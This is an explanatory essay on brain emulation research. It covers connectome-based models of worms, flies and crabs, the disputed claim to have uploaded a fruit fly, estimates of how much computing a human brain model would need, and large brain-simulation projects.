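The best-known evidence that details missing from a wiring diagram matter comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 30 neurons that drives the rhythmic movements of a crab's stomach. The neurobiologist Eve Marder has studied it for decades, and biologists know its wiring well. Yet different neuromodulators make the same wiring produce different rhythms, and some neurons switch from one rhythm to another. In 2004 Marder, Astrid Prinz and Dirk Bucher simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model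 of part of the ganglion, all with the same wiring but with different synapse strengths and neuron properties. Hundreds of thousands produced a realistic rhythm, and some of these had very different settings from one another.

The second finding partly helps the case for emulation, because a model can work without exactly the right numbers. But the numbers have to work in combination. Marder's group had already shown that averaging the settings of several working model neurons can produce one that behaves like none of them. An upload also has to match one individual, and two sets of numbers that produce the same behavior under normal conditions may produce different behavior under stress. For example, crab ganglia that behave alike at ordinary temperatures can fail in different ways when researchers heat them.

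### Does an emulator have to crack the neural code?

John Horgan makes a more general objection in Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. He argues that uploading must wait until scientists crack the neural code, the rules by which brain activity becomes perceptions, memories and intentions. In the 1930s Edgar Adrian found evidence of a rate code, in which a sensory neuron fires faster as a stimulus gets stronger, up to about 200 spikes per second. In a temporal code the timing of the spikes also matters, so 010101 and 100011 mean different things, although each contains three spikes. In a population code, the joint activity of many neurons carries the information. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Horgan that there may be no universal code, since hearing and smell seem to use different ones.

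Horgan also borrows a thought experiment from the neurobiologist Steven Rose, in which a "cerebroscope" records everything that happens in Rose's brain while he watches a red bus. Rose says the recording could not reveal what he feels, because his response depends on his whole history, including a day in childhood when a bus almost ran him over. Horgan concludes that nobody could extract a mind from a brain and transfer it to something else.

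That doesn't follow, because copying Rose's mind, unlike reading it, doesn't require interpreting the recording. In the same way, a program that emulates an old games console can run every game without its programmer knowing any of the plots. The near miss can affect Rose today only through traces it left in his brain and body, and a sufficiently complete copy would include them.

The neural code still matters, because it determines which details a modeller can leave out. An error of a few milliseconds in the timing of a model's spikes is harmless if neurons communicate only by their firing rates, but it corrupts the message if they use a temporal code. Rose also suspects that the brain processes information through genes and hormones, which a model made only of spiking neurons would leave out. Researchers can find out which details matter by building models of small nervous systems and comparing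 them with the animals.

### Four decades with the worm's wiring

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a model that does everything a living worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models with simulated bodies now reproduce some specific behaviours. Other models cover only part of the nervous system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, covers the core set of movement-related neurons.

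Randi and colleagues, at Princeton, measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. They held each of 113 worms still for up to 40 minutes and activated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. This covered 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded to the first consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

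For comparison, the researchers built a model from the worm's wiring. They used synapse counts as connection strengths, estimated the sign of each connection from the worm's genes, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But the model's predictions of response size had an R<sup>2</sup> below zero, which means they were less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair.

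Wrong guesses about the strengths and signs of the connections could have caused this poor agreement. Randi and colleagues tested this by choosing the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding connections missing from the map. The agreement improved but was still poor. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that wiring is enough, because it suggests that the model would have been inaccurate even with ideal strengths.

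Signalling outside the synapses is part of the explanation. The group repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides and some neuromodulators. In these worms, fewer pairs of neurons responded, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. In 53 pairs, the second neuron responded in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside the wiring. For instance, a neuron called RID strongly affected three types of neuron that it can reach through the wiring only in two or three steps. Those routes depend on single synapses that appear in just one of four mapped worms.

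Neuropeptides cannot be the whole explanation, since the wiring also predicted the mutants' responses poorly. The model's assumptions about how neurons behave may be wrong, and the worms' internal states may have changed between trials. The experiment may also have distorted the signals, since the engineered worms crawled at only about a seventh of the normal speed. The problem may also be worse in the worm than in animals with larger brains. The worm is about a millimetre long, so a peptide can quickly drift from one neuron to another, but drifting across a larger brain would take much longer.

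Another comparison supports the same conclusion as the Princeton results. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* sorted the worm's neurons into groups that fire together in a model based on its wiring. These groups differed meaningfully from those other researchers had found in the Princeton measurements.

The forty-year wait for a working emulation of the worm is weaker evidence against brain emulation than critics often claim, because for most of that time nobody could measure what the neurons were doing. Researchers have still recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once. The field is also small, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Princeton measurements predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than any model based on wiring did, so measured signals can supply some of the information missing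 from the wiring diagram.

This solution works much better for worms than for people. Biologists can recognise the same neuron in every worm, so they can combine measurements from many animals, but most human neurons have no exact counterpart in another brain. Activating each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, at one every 30 seconds, would take about 82,000 years.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

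Models of the fruit fly, *Drosophila*, have had more success. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult fly's brain and gave every neuron the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V<sub>rest</sub>)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is its input. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse between the two, or falls by that amount for each inhibitory one. Both quantities then decay, g over about τ = 5 milliseconds and v over about T = 20 milliseconds. If v rises from its resting value of −52 millivolts to −45, the neuron fires and v resets. With these numbers, a resting neuron fires if it receives spikes through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

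The 0.275 millivolts is the model's only free parameter. The other values came from earlier research, the connectome, and software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases. The model leaves out learning, gap junctions, neuropeptides, and the shapes of neurons.

To test the model, the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons. In every simulation, this triggered MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, or proboscis. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

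The researchers then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the flies' behaviour with the model's predictions.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 neuron types, or 95 percent. But most types of neuron have nothing to do with the proboscis, so predicting "no extension" every time would have been correct for 92 types, or 87 percent. A better measure of the model's success is that it identified 10 of the 14 types that do extend the proboscis, with only one false alarm.

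The model also made some surprising predictions that were correct. Biologists had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to food, but the model predicted that they suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. The model also predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would barely affect a neuron involved in grooming, although 78 synapses connect them to it directly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Counting only the direct synapses would have given the wrong answer, so the rest of the network must contain useful information.

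The model's mistakes fit the worm results. One neuron type it missed, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides. Another, Phantom, probably works by silencing a neuron that inhibits others. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are all silent until excited, so there is no activity to suppress. Shiu and colleagues also warn that its predicted firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

### Filling the gaps by training

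Another approach is to let a computer find the missing numbers. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections from wiring data and left 734 numbers free, including how quickly each type of neuron responds and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. They then trained the model like an ordinary neural network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from real neurons.

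Researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the predictions with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when the light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Taken together, the models predicted this preference correctly for all 32 neuron types where biologists know it. They also identified the T4 and T5 neurons as responding to motion in particular directions.

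The model needed both the wiring and the training. With the full wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, it still predicted the preferences for light or dark but predicted those for direction of motion poorly. When it was trained with only a coarse map of which cell types connect to which, it predicted neural activity poorly.

Even wiring and training together didn't always determine how a neuron would respond. One kind of T4 neuron, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. In the trained models, it preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and neither in a third group. The upward models had an average error of 5.297 on the motion task and the downward ones 5.316, a difference of less than half a percent. So models with the same wiring can do the task almost equally well even when their T4c neurons prefer opposite directions. But one measurement of T4c in a real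 fly is enough to pick out the right group, and the models in that group are also right about two of T4c's input neurons.

For uploading, the main weakness of this method is that the modeller has to know what the circuit is for. Biologists know that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, but nobody could define the task of a circuit that stores someone's memories of school precisely enough for a computer to train on it. The model also repeats one standard wiring pattern across the whole eye, so it describes fruit flies in general and not a particular fly.

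### How many neurons must someone record?

If wiring leaves several possibilities open, recordings from some of the neurons might settle which one is right. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many recordings that would take, using pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network stood in for a brain, and a "student" network had the same wiring but lacked the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons and then checked its predictions for the rest.

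A small number of recorded neurons was enough for the student to predict the others well above chance, but its predictions failed without the wiring. The number of recorded neurons needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly how many independent patterns it takes to describe what all the neurons are doing.

This is one of the more hopeful results for emulation because it suggests that a brain a million times larger might not need a million times as many recordings. Lappalainen and colleagues found something similar in artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. A model trained with the right wiring predicted the activity of individual neurons with a typical correlation of 0.85 when each neuron connected to 10 percent of those it could have reached, compared with 0.38 when each connected to 80 percent. Real brains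 are very sparsely connected, with each human neuron connecting to only a tiny fraction of the others.

Both results assume that the model contains the right kinds of parts. The student's neurons followed the same equations as the teacher's, and no signals like neuropeptides acted outside the wiring. The two fly circuits that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar modelled, one for a larva's movements and one for an adult's sense of direction, do fairly simple jobs. Nobody knows the dimensionality of everything a human brain can do over a lifetime. Since the scan destroys the brain, someone would have to make the recordings while the person was alive.

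### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the claim. The post followed a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats, while dots flicker in a picture of its brain. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

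Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) appeared two days later and explained the method. Eon had joined the brain model of Shiu, who now works there, to an existing simulation of a fly's body called NeuroMechFly. The two run in a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
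3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands such as "walk", "turn" or "groom".
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

Eon concedes that steps of 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. The virtual fly never takes off, and a real fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, so each step would last for about three wingbeats.

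More than 1,000 descending neurons carry signals from a fly's brain towards its body. Eon used only a handful whose roles biologists already knew, including two for steering and one for forward speed. Its engineers set by hand how much each neuron's activity affected the body. They compare these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine.

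In this case, though, the "engine" includes a large part of the nervous system. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements. Eon simulated none of them. Its brain model supplied the command to walk, and controllers trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. Eon also ran the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, but calls that model's activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did.

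The 91 percent almost certainly comes from Shiu's 2024 paper, and it doesn't measure the virtual fly's behaviour. Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions of the brain model, which had no body at the time, and 91 percent agreed with their experiments. Of these predictions, 106 were about the proboscis, and most of those were easy. The rest were 84 percent accurate. The company's other co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, gave a figure of 95 percent in an announcement that Human Progress reposted. That matches the result for the proboscis predictions, of which 101 out of 106 were correct.

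### Objections from supporters of uploading

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had privately advised Eon. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, and he later called the video and the claim misleading. Robin Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted Hayworth's criticism. Anders Sandberg, also an adviser, was more positive and said it would be exciting to see "what works and doesn't work here".

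The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model can hide the brain model's mistakes. If the controllers can already make the body walk and groom, even a random signal can produce movement that looks like a fly's. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests that the video would look much the same if three rules replaced the connectome: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

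An earlier virtual fly supports this objection. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies realistically, controlled by an artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies. This fly had no copy of a real fly's brain, so lifelike movement is very weak evidence that a brain model is right.

Even if the critics are right, Eon's brain model does turn taste and touch into a choice of behaviour through the fly's own wiring, and Shiu's shuffling test showed that the wiring matters for feeding. But the 2024 paper had already established this. The demonstration added a connection to a body, and most of the choices Eon made by hand were in that connection.

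Eon was open about most of these limits, though far fewer people will have read the caveats than saw the headline. Andregg's announcement says the fly cannot form long-term memories. The technical post says hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing, and warns against treating the demonstration as "a proof that structure alone is sufficient" to reproduce everything a fly does.

Andregg's main defence was that an upload can be partial, telling The Verge, "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* replies that by this standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, as is any brain model that uses real wiring. Andregg has a point, since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap also has levels of success. But Eon's fly is at best near the roadmap's level of generic brain activity, and the word "upload" suggests a model of a particular individual.

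### What would count as a valid test?

The field has no standard test of whether a model reproduces what a brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues rated published brain models on ten features, and none scored highly on all of them. They recommend checking a model against neural recordings that its builders did not use, against behaviour, and against what happens when researchers switch particular neurons on or off.

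The simplest test of a demonstration like Eon's is to replace the simulated brain and keep the same virtual body. Researchers could drive the body with shuffled wiring, with random signals and with the three-rule script. If viewers can't distinguish the results from the original, or measurements show no difference, the connectome isn't contributing anything visible. Eon's post reports no such comparison.

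A harder test would check the model's internal activity. The Carboncopies Foundation says that an emulation's neurons should fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't doing anything in particular. It suggests checking the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a bump of activity moves around as the fly turns. A good emulation should produce the bump without anyone programming it in. It should also respond differently when hungry, as a real fly does. The Princeton worm experiment is an example of how to set up this kind of test, because it provides thousands of measured responses for a model to predict.

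Neither test would show that the model had reproduced a particular animal. The foundation also asks whether an upload has the memories of the animal it came from. Researchers could test this in flies by training some to avoid one smell and others to avoid a second, scanning their brains, and giving the scans to modellers who don't know which fly learned what. Each emulation would then have to avoid the smell its fly had learned to avoid. The chance of getting all ten flies right by guessing is one in 1,024.

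Eon's current model would probably fail this test. It gives every synapse the same strength, so it would miss any memory the fly had stored by strengthening or weakening existing synapses without changing their number. Larger synapses are often stronger, so a better model might estimate their strength from their size in the images. Passing the test would be much stronger evidence for uploading than any video of a fly walking, because it would show that a scan had preserved something an individual had learned and that a model could use it.

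### What neuroscientists expect

The survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, *What are memories made of?* (2025), also asked neuroscientists what memories consist of. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than molecular details. This supports the basic idea behind scanning. But the only details a majority agreed were too small to matter were the positions of atoms within molecules and anything smaller. Respondents as a group did not rule out that larger molecular features are critical.

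The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that someone could extract memories from a preserved brain, about the same as for building an emulation from one. The answers about memories varied widely and may have formed two clusters, optimists and sceptics, so 40 percent is not a consensus. That estimate is compatible with the view, held by 70 percent of respondents, that memories lie mainly in connections and their strengths, because a scan might show every connection without showing how strong each one is.

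The respondents also estimated when emulation would have an even chance of being possible. Their median dates were 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. These are opinions about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and AI could speed up the research by more than the respondents expected. But the date for the worm is almost sixty years after biologists published its wiring, and the date for a human is long after Sandberg and Bostrom's mid-century estimate.

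## How fine must a brain model be, and can a computer run it?

The fly models of the previous section treat each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires. The fastest computers of 2026 can already do the arithmetic for a human brain model at that level of detail, but no foreseeable computer will run one that follows every molecule. Richard Jones, who doubted Kurzweil's nanorobots, thinks a faithful model must work at the scale of molecules.

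### The argument from molecules

On Soft Machines, Jones begins with the processor in a phone. No two processors are identical atom for atom, and nobody could simulate one at the level of its electrons. But a different computer can emulate it perfectly, because engineers designed its circuits with sharp thresholds. A voltage slightly above or below the intended level for a 1 still counts as a 1, so small physical differences don't affect the logic.

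Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect such a clean separation there. A brain's activity constantly strengthens some synapses, weakens others and changes which neurons connect, whereas running a program doesn't rewire a chip.

In 1995 the biologist Dennis Bray pointed out that a single protein can act as a logic gate. Some enzymes switch on or off when a particular small molecule binds to them and changes their shape. An enzyme that works only when two different molecules have bound to it acts as an AND gate, and its product can be the input to another enzyme. Networks of such proteins let an amoeba, which has no neurons, move towards food and away from poisons. Neurons inherited this chemistry and also use electrical signals, which themselves depend on proteins that change shape, such as the ion channels that open when the voltage across a membrane changes.

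Jones concludes that the molecule is the brain's basic unit of information processing, so a true simulation must model molecules and is therefore out of reach. In an article for The Conversation, he allows that emulation would be possible if someone could separate the brain's logical operations from the molecular detail.

### Does separation need a designer?

Nature has many separations that nobody designed, although Jones is right about the phone. Chemists, for example, predict many reactions from concentrations alone, without following single molecules. Evolution has also produced digital codes. DNA stores information in four distinct letters, which cells proofread as they copy them, and a neuron either fires a spike or doesn't. An animal whose behaviour changed with every small chemical fluctuation would probably not live long, which is a reason to expect some separation in brains too.

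None of this proves that the brain has a convenient level at which to model it. Sandberg and Bostrom treat that as a question for experiment and suggest several places where such a level might lie. A model might replace a synapse's detailed chemistry with a simple rule for how the synapse changes, or track concentrations instead of individual molecules. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals in each part of a cell. Two thought it might have to include the states or positions of protein complexes, at least at first.

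Bray's discovery doesn't settle the question either. Electrons do the processing in a phone, and an emulator ignores them.

Jones's point about synapses is stronger. The equation for each synapse contains numbers that depend on its molecules, differ between synapses and change with use. But this is mainly a problem for the scan. The model may need only the total number of receptors in each synapse, for example. It would have to simulate the molecules only if no simpler rule could predict how that total changes.

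### What thermal noise rules out

Water molecules constantly hit every protein in a warm cell, so the exact positions and motions of the protein's atoms change almost at once. A memory that depended on them would vanish just as fast. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a model can usually ignore energy differences below about 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, the typical thermal energy of a molecule.

They also use noise to argue against the objection that brains are analogue and computers digital. A 16-bit number can divide a range of 100 millivolts into steps of 1.5 microvolts. The background noise in recordings from brain tissue is tens of microvolts, so finer steps would only record the noise more precisely.

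Brains amplify some small events. Stimulating one neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, and a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow. An emulation would therefore soon behave differently from the original, but two perfect biological copies of a brain would also diverge, because the noise in each would differ. A reasonable standard is that the emulation does something the person might have done. Jones instead asks for a simulation that accurately predicts what the person will do, a test that even a perfect biological copy would fail if the brain is as random as he says.

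The noise argument rules out only a dependence on fast, fragile details. Stable details could still matter, such as chemical changes to proteins, which can last for minutes or longer. Some proteins are also present in a synapse in such small numbers that chance decides whether a chain of reactions goes ahead. A model can imitate chance with random numbers, but someone must first measure the odds.

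Research on memory shows which molecular details might matter in a brain model. Most proteins in a synapse last for days or weeks, while memories can last for decades. In 2024 Panayiotis Tsokas, Todd Sacktor, André Fenton and colleagues reported that two proteins, KIBRA and PKMζ, keep synapses strong by continually binding to each other, even as new copies of PKMζ replace the old. Blocking the binding disrupted month-old memories in mice. These proteins evidently matter, but because the memory outlives the individual molecules, a model might represent the proteins with one number per synapse.

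### How complicated is one neuron?

Dendrites carry signals to the cell body, but they also contain channels that boost some combinations of inputs. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that an artificial network needs at least two layers to predict the output of one pyramidal neuron, the main type in the cortex. Later experiments found dendrites that can compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both. The electrical pulses in these dendrites are largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger them, and shrink when it is stronger. Researchers had thought this computation needed a network of neurons.

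In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London set networks a harder task: predicting, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed computer model of a rat's pyramidal neuron would fire. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that their network had seven layers and 9.2 million adjustable numbers, although four layers did almost as well. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass far more current when the membrane around them is already active. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed these receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

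This result is evidence for both sides. A model like Shiu's, which treats a neuron as a single point, leaves out a lot of what a cortical neuron can do. But the network reproduced the neuron's output without representing any ion channels, as separation of levels would allow. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (2022), Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan used the same idea to save computing time. Their artificial network matched a detailed neuron model even in how NMDA receptors boost two inputs that arrive close together. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) suggests that such networks could make large simulations efficient.

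But both groups imitated computer models of neurons, and those models already left out most of the cell's chemistry, so neither result can show whether that chemistry matters.

If each of the 9.2 million numbers in such a network takes part in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, simulating one neuron would take 1.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second. Simulating all 86 billion neurons in the brain would take 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. The true figure should be lower, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few short dendrites. Simulating the 16 billion neurons of the cortex alone would take about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

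### Glia and learning

A brain also contains glia, cells that biologists long regarded as mere support for neurons. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom rated it only "possible" that an emulation would need them. The evidence that it would has since become stronger. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues put larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming didn't seem to move them forward. Activity built up in the fish's glia with each failed attempt, until the fish gave up for a while. Activating the glia made fish stop trying, and disabling them made fish less likely to give up, so a model containing only neurons would leave out part of what controls this behavior.

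Including glia would probably increase an emulation's memory needs more than its computing needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that modelling glia as finely as neurons would increase storage at least tenfold, but glial signals change over seconds, so a computer could update them much less often than neurons.

Learning has also turned out to be more varied than the usual models assumed. Under a common rule, a synapse strengthens when the neuron before it fires a few milliseconds ahead of the neuron after it. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues found that in the mouse hippocampus, a single long-lasting pulse in a neuron's dendrites can strengthen synapses active seconds before or after it. A modeller can capture this with a few extra numbers per synapse, without simulating molecules. But nobody knew in 2008 that models needed this rule, and Allen and Greaves would expect more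 such surprises. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation without any synaptic change would be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories.

### How much computing each level needs

Kurzweil's usual figure for the brain is 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, but *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also gives a higher one, for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection:

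10<sup>11</sup> neurons × 10<sup>3</sup> connections × 10<sup>2</sup> signals per second × 10<sup>3</sup> calculations per signal = 10<sup>19</sup>

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> floating-point operations per second plausible. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be necessary. AI Impacts (2015) estimated how much the brain's neurons communicate and assumed that the brain has the same ratio of calculation to communication as computers. According to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a digital neuron and its synapses usually need 1 to 10 million operations per second.

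The table compares these figures with the levels in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. The last column shows the number of doublings needed beyond LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that leads the November 2026 TOP500 list with 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second (TOP500, 2026).

| What the computer must do | Source | Operations per second | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perform tasks as well as a brain | Carlsmith | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | None |
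| Match the function of each region | Kurzweil | 10<sup>16</sup> | None |
| Match the brain's communication | AI Impacts | 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | None |
| Run typical digital neurons | Schons | 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> | None |
| Run a spiking network | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10<sup>18</sup> | None |
| Simulate details of neurons and connections | Kurzweil | 10<sup>19</sup> | 2 |
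| Track voltages and currents along each neuron's branches | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10<sup>22</sup> | 12 |
| Add concentrations of small molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10<sup>25</sup> | 22 |
| Add concentrations of proteins | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10<sup>26</sup> | 25 |
| Add states of protein complexes | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10<sup>27</sup> | 29 |
| Add where the complexes are | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10<sup>30</sup> | 39 |
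| Follow single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10<sup>43</sup> | 82 |

The lowest estimates have little relevance to uploading. Carlsmith asks how much computing power a machine would need to perform as well as a brain, using any software that works. An upload has to reproduce one particular brain, which may take far more computing power.

The figure of 10<sup>22</sup> for voltages and currents looks about ten times too high. The roadmap divides the brain into 10<sup>15</sup> compartments and cites an estimate of about 1,200 operations to simulate one of them for a millisecond. That comes to 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, close to the figure for the deep networks above. LineShine would then be nine doublings short of the required speed. If computers doubled in speed every 1.7 years, as the performance per dollar of AI chips does, they would reach it around 2042. But the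 top speed on the list took four years to double from 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second in June 2022. At that pace, computers would reach the required speed in about 2063.

AI data centres are closer when measured by 8-bit operations per second. A one-gigawatt centre that used all its electricity for NVIDIA's B300 chips could run about 900,000 of them, for a total of 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> such operations per second. But an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so rounding would wipe out most of the small voltage changes between one time step of a simulation and the next. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, also expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre, and thinks such an emulation is a few decades away.

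Sandberg and Bostrom's more optimistic hardware forecast was wrong. They extrapolated supercomputer prices and expected $1 billion to buy 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second by about 2022. In their cautious forecast, based on ordinary computers, they expected this by 2049.

Jones is right that nobody will simulate a whole brain molecule by molecule. Even if ordinary chips became 4,000 times more efficient, close to their practical limit, running such a model in real time would take about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, which is more than the Sun gives off. But his argument leaves out intermediate levels of detail. With the same chips, a model that tracked the concentrations of a hundred small molecules in every compartment would need about 600 megawatts, which a large data centre could supply. The computer would still have to be millions of times faster than LineShine, so such a model is possible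 in principle but not feasible for decades.

Carlsmith uses energy to argue that the brain can't be doing anywhere near 10<sup>43</sup> useful operations per second. A brain runs on 20 watts, and by Landauer's bound, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so the brain can erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive. It also limits only the computing a machine needs to match the brain's abilities. Simulating a physical process, such as a splash of water, can take far more computing than the process itself performs.

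### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project, the best-known attempt to build a detailed brain model, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne in 2005. Its model neurons had realistic branches and many types of ion channel, whereas most large simulations treat each neuron as a single point. By the time of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, the project was modelling a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons on a supercomputer with 8,000 processors. In a 2009 TED talk, Markram said that his team could build a human brain within ten years.

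The European Union adopted related goals for its Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In July 2014, neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter that eventually gathered more than 800 signatures. They argued that the project was too narrow, badly run and likely to fail. Its leaders had just dropped most research on cognition from the core plan. The signatories threatened a boycott unless the Commission had the project's science and management independently reviewed. In 2015, a mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism. Markram lost his leading role, and the project turned towards shared databases, brain atlases and computing services.

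In 2015 Markram and his colleagues published a simulation of a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. It reproduced the results of several experiments that they had not used to tune it. Their Blue Brain project later modelled 4.2 million neurons, about 2 percent of those in a rat's brain, and closed at the end of 2024. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. Neither project produced a working model of a whole rat or human brain.

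Markram's date was therefore badly wrong, but the failure is weaker evidence about whether emulation can ever work. No one had a complete wiring diagram of even a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, so his team had to infer most connections from statistical rules and the shapes of neurons, and a faster computer could not have supplied the missing data.

### Simulations the size of a human brain

Some simulations have matched the human brain in size by using much simpler neurons. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses on 27 processors, and one second of brain activity took 50 days to simulate. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. According to Schons, a human-scale test on about that many GPUs ran 120 times slower than real time, slowed by the connections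 between the GPUs.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used most of LineShine to simulate 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion synapses. They divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each block contains and how strongly the blocks connect. The scans can't show individual connections, so the program draws the synapses at random to fit these estimates and draws their strengths from a bell curve. The neurons are about as simple as those in Shiu's fly model. The synapses never change, so the model cannot learn.

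The model is as large as a human brain, but it doesn't copy any particular person's. Feng and colleagues present it as a tool for studying disorders such as epilepsy. To illustrate this use, they compare the spikes of 5,638 neurons under normal and epileptic conditions. They acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not yet match signals from real brain scans.

The simulation also shows why operations per second are a poor guide to what a computer can run. It sustained 24 petaflops (2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second), about 1 percent of the theoretical maximum of the processors it used. When a neuron fires, the computer has to find thousands of synapses scattered through its memory and do only a little arithmetic for each. It also has to report the firing to other processors in messages averaging 357 bytes, although its network works efficiently only with messages of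 several thousand bytes. LineShine's official speed comes from a test with large, orderly blocks of numbers. On another TOP500 benchmark, which uses memory less predictably, it reaches only 22 petaflops.

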